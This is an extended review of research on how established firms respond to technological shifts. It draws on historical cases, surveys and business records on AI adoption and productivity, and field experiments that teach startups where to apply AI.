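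In *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, Sosa compared two shifts in cancer drugs away from chemotherapy, one to small-molecule and the other to large-molecule drugs that target particular features of a cancer. Both shifts made the old research skills equally obsolete. For small molecules, incumbents could acquire all the new skills they needed, and they did not fall behind newcomers in research. For large molecules, incumbents and many newcomers could not acquire one necessary capability, and incumbents fell behind only the newcomers that owned it. So predicting how a firm will respond to a new technology requires knowing whether it can get the new skills as well as whether its old ones will become obsolete.

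Any firm can rent a general-purpose AI model, but few can train one. A publisher that only needs to use a model therefore resembles the makers of small-molecule drugs, while a software company that must build its own may be closer to the other case. Easy access also has a disadvantage, because competitors and customers get the same model.

That makes the question of complementary assets more pressing for firms that rent AI. They can ask early whether a newcomer with the same model would still need what they own. A hospital can say yes, since a newcomer would need a licence, operating theatres and patients' trust. Chegg's managers could point to their experts and content, but students turned out not to need either. Rothaermel and Hill think one might have predicted the answer correctly for biotechnology as early as 1973, when scientists first recombined DNA. But they add that it did not become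 obvious for at least a decade, during which many biotechnology firms tried and failed to become complete drug companies.

### What managers notice, and how they react to a threat

Polaroid, the instant-photography company, had the skills for digital imaging but failed to adapt. According to a 2000 study by Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti, it began research on electronic imaging in the early 1980s and was devoting 42% of its R&D spending to digital technologies by 1989. It had a prototype of a high-resolution digital camera by 1992 but did not sell one until 1996, when it had many competitors. Senior managers were used to a business that sold cameras cheaply and earned its profits on film. They kept looking for a digital product that would make money the same way, and gave little support to projects that wouldn't. Polaroid filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

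The company's researchers had absorbed the new technology well, but its managers did not change their belief about where profit comes from, which past success had made very hard to doubt. Chegg's managers made a comparable assumption when they expected language models to enlarge the market for a paid study service. The first company's history is only one case, but it suggests asking managers to write down, before a shift, what conditions would make the business stop making money.

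Researchers can also measure managers' attention without relying on anyone's memory. Eggers and Kaplan (2009), in *Cognition and Renewal*, compared the wording of chief executives' letters to shareholders with when established communications firms entered fiber optics. Firms entered sooner when the chief executive paid more attention to the emerging technology, and later when the chief executive focused on the existing one. How much this attention mattered also depended on the rest of the organization.

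Using annual letters to predict responses to AI is attractive because the letters predate the outcome and any public company has them. But a chief executive may write about a technology because the company has already decided to enter it, in which case the letter reflects a plan rather than a trait. Early entry is also not the same as a good response. By 2026 almost every company can be expected to mention AI in its annual letter, so counting mentions would separate firms much less well than it did for fiber optics.

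Noticing a danger may also make an organization respond worse. In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton described a pattern they called threat rigidity, which they found in research on individuals, groups and organizations. Under threat, people take in less information and rely more on what they already believe, and decisions move up to fewer people. The organization falls back on its most practised behaviour. This works well when the threat is familiar, such as a recession, but badly when the old behaviour is the problem. They built the theory from existing findings, so their paper did not show how often companies react this way.

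In a 2005 study of how American newspaper companies responded to the internet, Clark Gilbert distinguished two ways a company can get stuck. It may be unable to move money into something new, or it may spend the money but keep working as before. A strong sense of threat helped newspapers overcome the first problem, because the danger to their advertising income persuaded them to fund online operations generously. But it made the second problem worse, as managers of the printed paper took tighter control, experimented less, and tended to produce a copy of the printed newspaper online.

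Given Gilbert's finding, a large AI budget announced in alarm shows that a company can move money, but it is little evidence that anyone there is free to change the work. The finding also complicates decision authority as a predictor, because the central control that releases the money can then prevent the trials that would show what to buy with it. Gilbert studied only a small number of companies, so how often this happens is unknown.

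### Separate units

At some of the newspapers Gilbert studied, the online business avoided this trap by operating as a separate unit, with advice from people outside the industry. Its managers could see the internet as an opportunity even while the parent company saw a threat, and they were less inclined to copy the printed product. Gilbert therefore favoured using the sense of threat to win funding and then giving the new business its own organization. Clayton Christensen, the Harvard professor who popularized the term "disruption", had also recommended separate organizations, because he thought an established company's processes would always favour its best existing customers.

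Chandy and Tellis (2000), in *The Incumbent's Curse*, describe two divisions at the Japanese watchmaker Hattori-Seiko that had their own research, design and manufacturing and competed to develop new products. In 1969 the company, already a dominant maker of mechanical watches, became the first to sell a quartz watch. The leading Swiss producer entered the quartz market much later. Chandy and Tellis suggest that autonomous divisions like these may help explain why some large firms stay inventive, but say they had no precise measure to test this.

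In 2004, Erwin Danneels questioned whether separation should be recommended so generally. An established company's advantage over a start-up lies in what it already has, such as customers and technical staff, and a unit cut off from the parent may lose the use of them. IBM's history shows that conflict between the old and new businesses can also return after separation. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) examines IBM's move into personal computers, which began with a largely independent unit. The unit did very well at first. But it shared IBM's name and corporate customers with the mainframe business, and as it grew, the two businesses increasingly wanted to use them in different ways. IBM reduced the unit's independence and later lost its lead in personal computers.

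Whether a new activity belongs in a separate unit probably depends on whether it needs the existing business's assets. A separate unit suited online news because the parent contributed mainly money. AI that drafts medical notes, however, is of little use away from the doctors who have to read them. A separate AI group that writes software for no particular department would have the same problem as the bank whose researchers publish while its branches work as before.

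### How often incumbents fail

Researchers choose cases partly because they are dramatic, so the cases so far may overstate how often established firms lose. To get a count, Chandy and Tellis traced major innovations back to 1850 in 49 categories of consumer durables and office products, each with sales of more than a million units in 1994. Over four years, they and their assistants worked through more than 250 books and 500 articles, mostly written near the time of the events. Three experts rated how far each innovation departed from earlier technology and how much it improved on earlier products. Of the 64 innovations with complete records, 53 qualified as radical.

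Incumbents, meaning firms that sold the previous generation of the product, introduced 47% of the radical innovations. Their share rose from 27% before the Second World War to 74% (17 of 23) afterwards. The share from firms with more than 2,500 employees rose from 17% to 74%, even though such firms never made up more than about 0.25% of American manufacturers. Size seemed to help incumbents in particular. Large incumbents introduced almost twice as many radical products as smaller ones, but among firms new to a category, small firms introduced far more than large ones.

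Chandy and Tellis's count is strong evidence against the belief that incumbents hardly ever introduce radical products, but it doesn't show that most incumbents respond well. If a category had ten established firms, and one introduced the radical product while the other nine went under, Chandy and Tellis would record a success for incumbents. Judging a particular firm requires the proportion of incumbents that coped, which the count doesn't give. Being first to sell a product also doesn't mean profiting from it, and the sample includes only categories that went on to sell in large numbers.

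In 2015, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested Christensen's theory by asking industry experts whether it fitted 77 cases he had used to illustrate it. The theory describes incumbents that keep improving their products, overshoot what customers need, have the ability to respond to a cheaper rival, and fail anyway. The experts' answers matched all four elements in only seven cases. Many of the companies had troubles that the theory doesn't cover, or had no realistic way of responding. In the theory's defense, Christensen et al. (2018) maintain that people still widely misunderstand its core concepts. This may be so, but if even specialists struggle to apply the theory to past cases, it is not much help in predicting how current ones will turn out.

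In 2013 Anna Bergek and colleagues reached a similar view of the literature from the history of cars and gas turbines. They argued that researchers had overestimated newcomers' ability to destroy established industries and underestimated incumbents' ability to combine new technologies with old ones. Successful incumbents had to improve their existing technology quickly, acquire the new one, and fit the two together, all at the same time. The newcomers Tesla and BYD have since become two of the largest sellers of electric cars, so conclusions about the car industry may depend on the period studied.

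None of these counts includes firms that reacted to a change that never came, so they can't show which traits protect against that mistake. In photolithography, for example, engineers repeatedly expected optical machines to reach their limits and explored replacements that used X-rays or electron beams. Henderson's *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994) showed that optical lithography lasted longer than expected. A company that had abandoned it because of those forecasts would have overreacted.

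### How much carries over to AI

The results are firmest when they rest on traits recorded at the time, such as cash, R&D spending and the wording of shareholder letters, and weakest when they depend on labels researchers attached afterwards. Nobody at Kasper thought of the proximity aligner as an architectural innovation, and an analyst rating Kasper's openness to new designs in 1973 would have seen a firm that had just introduced a new design. Descriptions of Polaroid's managers as captive to their old business call for the same caution, because admirers might have praised those managers for discipline if instant film had remained popular.

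Carter (2020), in *Putting choice in the spotlight to advance theory on organizational adaptation*, has a different objection to most of this research. He argues that explaining results by the characteristics of firms and technologies leaves out the choices that connect the two, so it cannot adequately show why or how firms adapt. This omission is a problem for managers, though not for investors who want only a prediction, because a manager who knows that cash-rich steelmakers did better still doesn't know what they bought or when.

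Speed is the most obvious difference between these histories and AI. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, and computer makers' returns began to fall in 1983. The steelmaker Nucor opened its first small mill in 1969, and the change in steel came in 1981. Xerox, which had invented the core technology of plain-paper copiers, took almost eight years to answer its rivals' small copiers, and it survived but lost half its market share. Chegg saw the effect of ChatGPT within about four months. When change is that fast, a firm doesn't have time to follow Rothaermel and Hill's advice to see which assets keep their value and then build up its research. What it already has when the change arrives matters more, which strengthens the case for looking at traits measured beforehand. However, many organizations will have longer than Chegg did, such as water utilities, whose customers can't replace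 them with a chatbot.

The histories apply best to companies that sell a product AI can now supply or alter. For these companies, complementary assets look the most useful to examine, because evidence from several industries supports their importance and a firm can check its assets before it knows the outcome. The evidence on architectural knowledge applies most directly to companies that design their own AI products. For organizations that only use AI, it offers a plausible analogy.

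The histories are much less useful for public agencies. A tax office that misjudges AI has no competitor to replace it and no profits whose decline would reveal the mistake. This research also doesn't measure how well an organization handled a new danger. A steelmaker could ignore the arc furnace for ten years and lose only its own money, but a hospital that ignores attackers' growing skill also puts its patients at risk.

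## Surveys and business records: which firms adopt AI and gain from it

Researchers study how firms use AI through surveys, job advertisements, company accounts and software logs. These records are a fairly good guide to which firms adopt AI, but a much weaker guide to which firms respond well.

### How many firms use AI

The broadest American figures come from the Census Bureau, which added detailed questions about AI to its regular business survey between November 2025 and January 2026. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or accounting. The figure was 32% when weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used AI. By late April 2026 the share of all firms had risen slightly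 to 19.8%, according to Census figures that Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) cite in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*.

Most of this use is narrow. Of the firms that used AI, 57% did so in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, and just 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. Bonney and colleagues also found that employees used AI in some firms that had not formally adopted it, and that workers in some firms that had adopted it did not use it for their own tasks.

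Other surveys from the same weeks give far higher numbers. Allen (2026) compared three of them in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve.

| Survey (late 2025) | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's business survey | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers at firms that use language models | 54% |
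| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers at firms that use any AI | 78% |

Allen thinks most of the disagreement between surveys comes from what each one counts and whom it samples. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but firms with 250 or more employ over half the workforce. In an economy of 95 firms with 10 workers each and 5 firms with 400 each, if 14 of the small firms and 4 of the large ones use AI, 18% of firms use it, but those firms employ 59% of the workers.

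Weighting can't explain the whole gap, though, since the Census survey's employment-weighted figure is 32% and the executives' survey gives 78%. The wording probably matters too. The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in the previous two weeks, while the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends to executives, offers a list of technologies to tick, and a list helps people remember. Allen adds that executives may now feel some pressure to report AI use, and that Census respondents may think the question refers only to substantial use.

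Survey wording can change which traits appear linked to AI adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". When it began asking about AI in any business function, manufacturing's reported adoption rate immediately more than doubled, rising by 7.5 percentage points. The link between firm size and adoption also became stronger; small and medium-sized firms had reported similar rates under the old question. A large firm can easily answer yes to the broader question, because one department using one chatbot is enough.

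### What executives have noticed so far

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest international survey of executives, covering leaders of nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Central banks recruited most of the executives, who answer without pay. The American data come from the Atlanta Fed's survey, where staff check respondents' identities. This matters because in some paid online surveys aimed at particular groups, up to 80% of respondents have turned out to be impostors.

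Across the four countries, 69% of firms used some form of AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. Yotzov and colleagues counted a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, and roughly estimated that AI had raised productivity by an average of about 0.29% over the three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all.

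The executives expected much larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4% and cutting employment by 0.7%. American employees, asked the same questions, thought AI would slightly increase employment at their firms. The executives have a good record of forecasting their own sales and staffing a year ahead under ordinary business conditions, but Yotzov and colleagues warn that the recent past is a poor guide to AI.

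In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 750 finance executives how much AI had raised labour productivity, and the average answer for 2025 was 1.8%. The executives also estimated how AI had changed their firms' revenue and headcount. The gain in revenue per worker calculated from those estimates was smaller, at about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and about 0.4% elsewhere. Baslandze and colleagues suspect that revenue rises later than the work improves. Another possible explanation is that executives overrate tools they have chosen to buy.

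When asked why they had not invested in AI, 42% of firms said it was not mature enough and 36% said their staff lacked training. A firm that gives the first reason might be right to wait, or might be missing a real advance. Finding out which would require testing the tools on that firm's own work, which the survey did not do.

Many companies could not tell whether their AI spending had paid off. In September 2026, VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* surveyed people at organizations with at least 100 employees, along with consultants who serve them. Only 10% of the organizations had a finance-reviewed figure for the return on their AI infrastructure. The share without one was 91% among those planning to adopt a new computing platform within a year and 89% among those with no plans, so the decision to spend more seems to have had little to do with whether earlier spending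 had paid off. Executives may therefore report no effect from AI because nobody measured it.

### Which firms adopt

Researchers repeatedly find the same traits among firms that adopt AI, across countries and methods. In the British part of the executives' survey, larger, more productive and better-paying firms were more likely to use AI, as were firms with younger directors. Older firms used it less, although that link weakened once Yotzov and colleagues controlled for the other traits.

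Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2025), in *Adoption of AI by Firms*, reviewed earlier research from several countries and found that larger firms, younger firms, and those with more R&D and digital technology adopt AI more. They also compared German firms' AI use with traits recorded in the previous survey period, which makes it less likely that AI use caused the traits. Firms that did R&D continuously were about 15 percentage points more likely to use AI than firms that did none, and firms that did R&D occasionally were 11 points more likely. These differences are large, since only 12% of German firms used AI in 2023. The share of graduates on the staff also strongly predicted the use of generative AI.

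This supports Cohen and Levinthal's view that related knowledge helps a firm take in outside technology, even though most of these firms bought their AI. The share of German AI users that bought it rose from 60% in 2019 to 70% in 2023. Czarnitzki and colleagues also cite French research in which growth was most erratic among firms that bought AI, and less erratic where more of the staff were technology engineers and technicians. This is a rare hint that in-house skill affects how firms fare after buying AI, but erratic growth is an indirect sign of a bad response.

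Software records don't depend on respondents' memories. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for organizations, and matched some of them to the financial reports of American public companies. All the authors were OpenAI staff or paid contractors, and OpenAI released only a random sample of the matched companies, to protect commercial information. Customers were larger and more valuable than other public companies. They also spent more, relative to their size, on R&D and on selling and administration, which Chatterji and colleagues take as a sign of earlier investment in organizational capabilities.

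Chatterji and colleagues count any firm without an OpenAI account as a non-adopter, so their comparison group includes many firms that use a rival's AI. If those firms resemble OpenAI's customers, the true gap between AI users and non-users is wider than the measured one. In their data, the amount of text OpenAI's system produced for firms that had signed up by June 2025 grew almost fourfold by March 2026. A survey that asks only whether a firm uses AI would not capture this growth.

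Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied 24 industries in 15 European Union countries from 2021 to 2025. Industries that had invested more in technology skills and organization before 2021 adopted more AI. Adoption was lower where many firms reported a mismatch between AI and their own situation, such as missing data, missing expertise or incompatible systems. This link grew stronger over time, while adoption's links with cost and with legal or privacy worries weakened. Cette and colleagues point out that the expertise shortage may partly result from adoption, since firms often discover what they lack only after they start.

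Cette and colleagues also found that, in industries with high staff turnover, adoption was lower where hiring and firing rules were strict. A forecast based on a firm's traits might therefore work in one country but not in another. Because the study compares industries, its results don't establish that a skilled firm adopts sooner than an unskilled one in the same industry.

A more serious problem with all of these studies is that size, wealth and skill are correlated, so any of them could be the reason a firm adopts early. Yotzov and colleagues analyzed several traits together and found that productivity, size, pay and the directors' age each still predicted adoption. But this method can separate only the recorded traits, and an unrecorded one, such as shrewd management, would raise most of them at once.

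If AI has had only the small reported effects on productivity at most firms, it can't be the main reason that adopters are more productive, so most of them must have been ahead already. Crediting AI with the whole difference would overstate its benefit. The same caution applies to Bonney and colleagues' finding that firms using AI more broadly also performed better commercially.

### Experience with an earlier technology

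To separate a trait's effect from the effects of everything that comes with it, researchers need an outside event that changed the trait, as the pandemic did for remote work. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, asked whether firms that hired more remote workers in 2021 and 2022 were later quicker to adopt generative AI.

The data cover nearly all full-time job advertisements posted online in the United States from 2017 to September 2024. Schubert recorded what share of each firm's advertisements offered remote or hybrid work, and later what share mentioned generative AI, either as a skill or as part of the job. Because a modern, well-run firm might score high on both measures, he used instrumental variables instead of a simple comparison.

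Schubert's main instrument is competition for workers. If one insurer recruits in a city where most other employers offer remote work, and a similar insurer recruits where few do, the first will face more pressure to offer it, whatever its managers think of it. As a check, he used a second instrument, the length of commutes before the pandemic in the places where a firm recruited, because workers with long commutes value remote work more.

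He estimates that an extra 10 percentage points of remote hiring raised the share of job advertisements mentioning generative AI in 2023 and 2024 by 0.4 points. For a firm that posts 1,000 jobs, that means 100 more remote jobs followed by about 4 more that mention generative AI. The effect was 0.7 points when he compared occupations within the same firm, which removes the influence of anything that affects the whole firm equally, such as its wealth or its chief executive.

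Schubert argues that adopting one technology prepares a firm for the next. Remote work made firms buy cloud systems, secure their data and hire people with technical and managerial skills, and firms with more of those skills then adopted generative AI faster. Executives also mentioned the same kinds of data and security spending to investors when discussing each technology. This resembles Cohen and Levinthal's argument that capacity accumulates. Because the firms in Schubert's estimate had been pushed into remote hiring, the result also suggests that experience can build this capacity even in firms with no special interest in new technology.

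The effect was larger at firms that later ordered staff back to the office. Schubert interprets these orders as a sign that remote work went badly there, and suggests that the firms turned to AI to make up for the difficulty of running remote teams. Firms that issued these orders may also have leaders who like to push changes from the top, including AI.

The instrument may partly reflect how easily a firm can hire people who know generative AI, because cities where many employers offer remote work tend to have many software companies. Schubert adjusts for each firm's industry and its technology hiring before the pandemic, and in some estimates for the metropolitan area. These adjustments reduce the problem but can't remove it.

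Job advertisements also miss employees who learn to use a chatbot on the job, and firms that aren't hiring. Schubert reasonably treats the mentions as a sign of a firm's official policy, but he measured only whether firms responded, so hiring for AI skills could be a good adaptation or an expensive fad.

### The productivity J-curve in American factories

Researchers need performance data over several years to learn whether AI helps the firms that adopt it. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to collect data on manufacturers' AI use in 2017 and 2021, then linked it to official records for tens of thousands of businesses over nearly a decade. The paper studies industrial AI, meaning systems that learn from data to make predictions or recommendations, such as a camera that spots faulty parts. The records end in 2022,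 so the results predate the spread of chatbots.

Plants that used more AI were at first less productive. A plant one standard deviation higher on the index of AI use (roughly, a typical distance from the average) had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour, capital and materials used. The comparison adjusts for size, computer systems and earlier data projects. The loss is more striking because managers presumably adopt AI where they expect to benefit from it.

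McElheran and colleagues then used an instrument and estimated a loss of roughly 44%. Such an estimate can be much larger than the simple one because better-run plants may choose AI more often, which hides some of the damage, and because errors in measuring AI use push a simple estimate towards zero. The larger figure also applies only to businesses whose adoption depended on the instrument, which McElheran and colleagues identify as those whose adoption was not held back by the level of AI expertise at the plant. It excludes digitally advanced companies that would have adopted AI anyway, where they don't expect such losses.

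The instrument is tied to expertise, and a plant with AI specialists probably has other capable staff who raise productivity in ways unrelated to AI. That flaw would make AI look better than it is, so it can't explain the loss, though other flaws might. The direction of the result is more credible than its size. McElheran and colleagues found losses with several methods, but a factory that really became 44% less productive would struggle to stay open for long.

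A fall in productivity followed by a rise is called the productivity J-curve. In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained it largely as a problem of measurement. If a factory has 100 workers who make 1,000 units, and 10 of them spend a year cleaning data and retraining, output drops to 900. Measured productivity falls by 10%, because the statistics don't count the clean data and new skills the factory has gained. When the new system helps all 100 workers make 1,100 units, measured productivity jumps.

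McElheran and colleagues found that the fall in factories' productivity also reflected real disruption. Plants that used AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots, shed workers and earned lower profits.

The rise came later and was uneven. Among younger plants, those one standard deviation higher in AI use had about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Among firms of all ages, the same difference in AI use was associated with 0.8% employment growth over four years, while the sector as a whole lost 1.5% of its jobs. These figures include only businesses that survived, so they overstate the average gain for all businesses that tried AI, by an unknown amount. McElheran and colleagues also don't know what year each plant adopted AI, so they can't say how long the dip lasted.

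Older plants accounted for much of the loss, while start-ups with a growth strategy did better. Part of the explanation is that older plants that adopted AI often dropped structured management practices that had made them productive. McElheran and colleagues calculate that this accounts for roughly half of those plants' productivity losses. In an April 2025 version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, the share was about a third. The two versions are eight months apart, and the difference shows how much the figure depends on the method. Both shares are accounting results and don't establish cause, because a plant in trouble for some other reason might abandon its targets and lose productivity at the same time.

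Even with that doubt, the finding makes management practices harder to use as a predictor. An investor who scored these older plants' practices before they adopted AI would have rated many of them highly, but the scores would have been out of date once the plants started using it. It might be more useful to ask whether managers plan to keep their existing checks running while they get a new system working. For example, a plant that stops its weekly defect review because a camera now inspects every part loses its way of checking whether the camera works.

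The losses also look different at the level of the whole firm. In companies that used AI at some plants, the plants without it had about 40% higher labour productivity, as estimated by the instrumental method. If anything like that holds, a company with many sites can recover at one what it loses at another, which would give larger firms an advantage separate from wealth or skill. However, the estimate is surprisingly large and should be treated with the same caution as the 44%.

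Yu and colleagues looked for a J-curve among the largest American companies, those in the S&P 500. They collected the paragraphs about AI from each company's annual report to regulators, which it cannot legally falsify, and had a language model score them from 1 (no AI use) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and 10% scored 4, up from a combined 5% in 2022. Technology companies made up two thirds of the high scorers.

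Profit margins followed a J-curve, falling and then rising as scores went from no adoption to deep adoption. Yu and colleagues found no link with revenue per employee, and they make no claim about cause. Their scoring also partly builds in the result. Profitable AI businesses are more likely to score high because a company gets a 4 only if it states what financial benefit it expects from AI, and a 5 only if AI is central to its financial performance. A firm that used AI well but didn't mention it to investors would score 1.

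### Who decides, and where the specialists come from

The study closest to the ideal design, published in 2021 by Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, examines the 2008 financial crisis and the recession that followed. It draws on interviews with firms in ten countries and on American census records. The researchers knew how much power each firm had given its plant managers before the crisis, over matters such as hiring and investment, so they could compare how firms with different arrangements coped with a shock that none of them had chosen.

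A crisis can favour centralized firms, because local managers may avoid painful decisions. It can also favour firms that delegate, because conditions change quickly from place to place and the people on the spot can respond. Firms that had delegated more authority did better than centralized ones in the most turbulent industries, which supports the second argument. Aghion and colleagues don't claim that delegation is best in calmer times.

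AI also brings turbulence, but different people may have the useful knowledge. In a recession, a plant manager is the first to know that a local customer has stopped ordering. When an AI model improves, the first person to understand it may be a specialist at headquarters, while only people at the plant know whether the improvement matters there. A firm that delegates everything could end up with thirty plants each testing the same product. Aghion's results are good evidence that where decisions are made can predict how a firm handles a shock, but weaker evidence for handing AI decisions to local managers.

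Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used more than 460 million job records to follow AI workers as they moved between some 16,000 American firms from 2010 to 2023. Firms became more productive when they hired AI workers from companies that had invested in AI, as long as those companies were flat (had few layers of management) and developed products through rapid, repeated experiments (the lean startup method). Hiring from companies without these traits brought little benefit. Wang and colleagues think flat, experimental workplaces produce generalists who understand how AI fits into a business. This is only indirect evidence about how flat organizations respond to AI, because the study measured gains at the firms that hired their workers.

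The trait therefore belongs to the previous employer, and the study doesn't show that flat firms gain more from AI. It does suggest that a hierarchical firm might acquire some of the same ability by considering where its recruits learned their work. It also suggests that the number of AI specialists, the usual measure of in-house knowledge, is less reliable than it seems, since two firms with ten specialists each could have gained very different amounts.

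### Replacing a model that already works

Most of these studies treat AI adoption as a one-time event. But the models keep changing, and a firm that adopted AI in 2024 has since had to decide several times whether to switch to a newer one. Each decision is a small case of responding to a capability shift, because the firm has to judge whether an advertised improvement would help with its own work.

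Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports on an October 2026 VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of them had replaced the model inside a working product while keeping the rest of the application. Of that group, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, including 36% who needed more than a month. Only 13% found it almost effortless. The new model did as well as the old one or better in 55% of cases. In the other 45%, either performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or it went back to the original model.

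The difficulty comes from what engineers have built around the old model, such as its instructions and the tools it can call. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told Marshall that executives often assume a newer model will bring better results, which is often untrue. Box now tests each model together with the surrounding code to find which pairing works. PayPal had fine-tuned a small model for a shopping assistant, meaning it trained the model further on the company's own examples. Fine-tuning doesn't carry over to a replacement, so PayPal had to start again with every new model. It has since decided to do less fine-tuning.

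PayPal's case shows a drawback of expertise that the theory of absorptive capacity leaves out. Skilled staff can adapt a model closely to the firm's needs, which makes it work better now but harder to replace later. The companies that Marshall describes deal with this by keeping their choice of model reversible. Customers of Tetrate, which sells software that picks a model for each request, start with one team and expand its use only if the answers stay as good and costs fall.

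Going back to the old model can be a good response if someone compared the two and the old one was still available. The survey groups companies that went back with those that had to rebuild their application, so it can't show how many of the 45% had made a mistake and how many had caught one in time. It also didn't cover why companies switched. Marshall doesn't report whether companies with more specialists, or with their own tests, switched more smoothly, although the same survey could have included those questions.

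## Field experiments: what changes when managers learn about AI

Surveys can't easily separate the effect of knowing about AI from the effect of a firm's size or wealth, so some researchers have randomly chosen which managers receive information about AI. Six such experiments appeared in 2025 and 2026. One tracked firms' revenue, and the others mostly recorded beliefs and plans.

### Finding where AI is useful

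Hyunjin Kim and Dahyeon Kim of the business school INSEAD and Rembrand Koning of Harvard ran an experiment that tracked revenue. Their working paper, *Mapping AI into Production* (March 2026), is about the difficulty of working out which parts of a firm's work AI can improve and what has to change for that to happen, which they call the mapping problem.

The problem matters because speeding up one task often does little for the whole firm. The usability expert Nielsen points out in *Redesigning Workflows for AI* that if a job has ten steps of equal length and AI doubles the speed of one, the job still takes 95% as long. If AI could take over four of the steps entirely, the time would fall by up to 40%, but somebody has to notice that AI can do those four together. Managers tend to start with the tasks in front of them, such as emails and customer questions, and the time they save is lost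 at the next slow step.

The trial took place in the autumn of 2025 inside INSEAD's AI Founder Sprint, an online accelerator, which is a short programme that trains young companies and introduces them to investors. It covered 515 startups with a median team of four people. About half had launched a product and a third had revenue, according to Buteau, in *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*. A computer assigned 255 startups to the treatment group and 260 to the control group. To make the groups similar at the start, it did this within sets of startups from the same continent with similar commercial progress and prior AI use.

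Both groups received about $25,000 in credits and software from companies such as OpenAI and Google Cloud, three hours of technical training a week, and the same chance to pitch to investors. They differed only in what they studied in a weekly one-hour workshop. The control group learned standard startup methods, such as how to describe an ideal customer and test a business idea. The treated group studied how other companies had reorganized their work around AI. For example, FazeShift handles the collection of customers' payments, which usually takes eight steps, with clerks copying figures between spreadsheets, bookkeeping software and bank websites. FazeShift had AI carry out the whole sequence and left people only the cases it flagged. Ryz Labs used AI to build three versions of the same product at once, so it could test them all before choosing one.

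By the end, treated startups had found an average of 8.8 uses for AI, 44% more than the control group's 6.1. Both groups used AI about equally for writing and research, and the extra uses were mostly in product development and strategy. Treated startups also completed 12% more tasks. They did more internal work, such as building products and financial models, but no more selling or pitching. They were 11 percentage points, or 18%, more likely to gain paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. Their demand for outside capital was 39.5% lower, while their demand for workers was about the same.

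This experiment is the best evidence so far that knowing where to use AI affects a firm's results. Random assignment rules out the usual explanation that better companies learn more about AI. Only 1.6% of the startups dropped out, so failed startups missing from the data can't account for much of the gain.

### What the revenue figure means

The revenue gain came mostly from a few companies and was largest among the top tenth of startups by revenue. In *The Mapping Problem*, a commentary written with AI assistance, thinkingaides questions a chart in the paper that shows 48.1% of the control group and 46.6% of the treated group with any revenue. These figures are probably from the end of the programme, since only a third of the startups had revenue at the start. If so, the median startup in each group had no revenue.

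An average can nearly double in those conditions even if most firms see no change. Suppose that 52 of 100 startups earn nothing, 38 earn $1,000 and 10 earn $10,000, for a total of $138,000. If only the top ten earned more, at $22,400 each, the total would be $262,000, or 1.9 times as much. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one of the trial's successes, a startup that built an AI system to check compliance and price bids without hiring technical staff. It went from no revenue to $40,000 and four paying customers in ten weeks.

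The chart also fits poorly with the gain in paying customers. If an 11-point gain is an 18% increase, about 61% of the control group had paying customers, yet only 48% had revenue. Perhaps some founders counted customers who had agreed to pay but hadn't done so. The figures came from founders' weekly progress reports. Independent reviewers checked each reported use of AI and removed duplicates, which is more care than most surveys take, but founders' customer counts are harder to check.

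Researchers often register their plans before an experiment so that they can't choose their main result afterwards. The plan for *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025) listed three primary outcomes: the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and whether the startup still existed six months later. Revenue was a secondary outcome, though having any revenue counted towards the index. The paper came out before the six months were over. The plan also called for capping extreme financial figures at the 90th and 95th percentiles, so that a handful of startups would not determine the average. That is sensible, but when the gain lies mostly above the 90th percentile, its estimated size can depend heavily on where the cap falls.

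The drop in demand for capital also needs careful reading, because Kim and colleagues planned to measure it by founders' expectations. The 39.5%, or about $220,000, is therefore a reduction in what founders hoped to raise. Treated founders may have needed less money because AI did more of the work. They had also studied the case of Ranger, a software-testing company that sold its service first and put off raising money until late, and they may have adopted that strategy. The Harvard institute, where Koning co-directs a laboratory, wrote that the result proves AI lets firms grow without a proportional increase in inputs, but a ten-week record of founders' intentions is not enough to prove that.

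The researchers also estimated that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. They used the workshops as an instrument, which assumes that the workshops affected revenue only by increasing the number of uses. But the same case studies also covered when to raise money and how to turn a service into a product, and either lesson could have raised revenue by itself. The estimate of the workshops' overall effect is therefore much more reliable than the estimate for each additional use.

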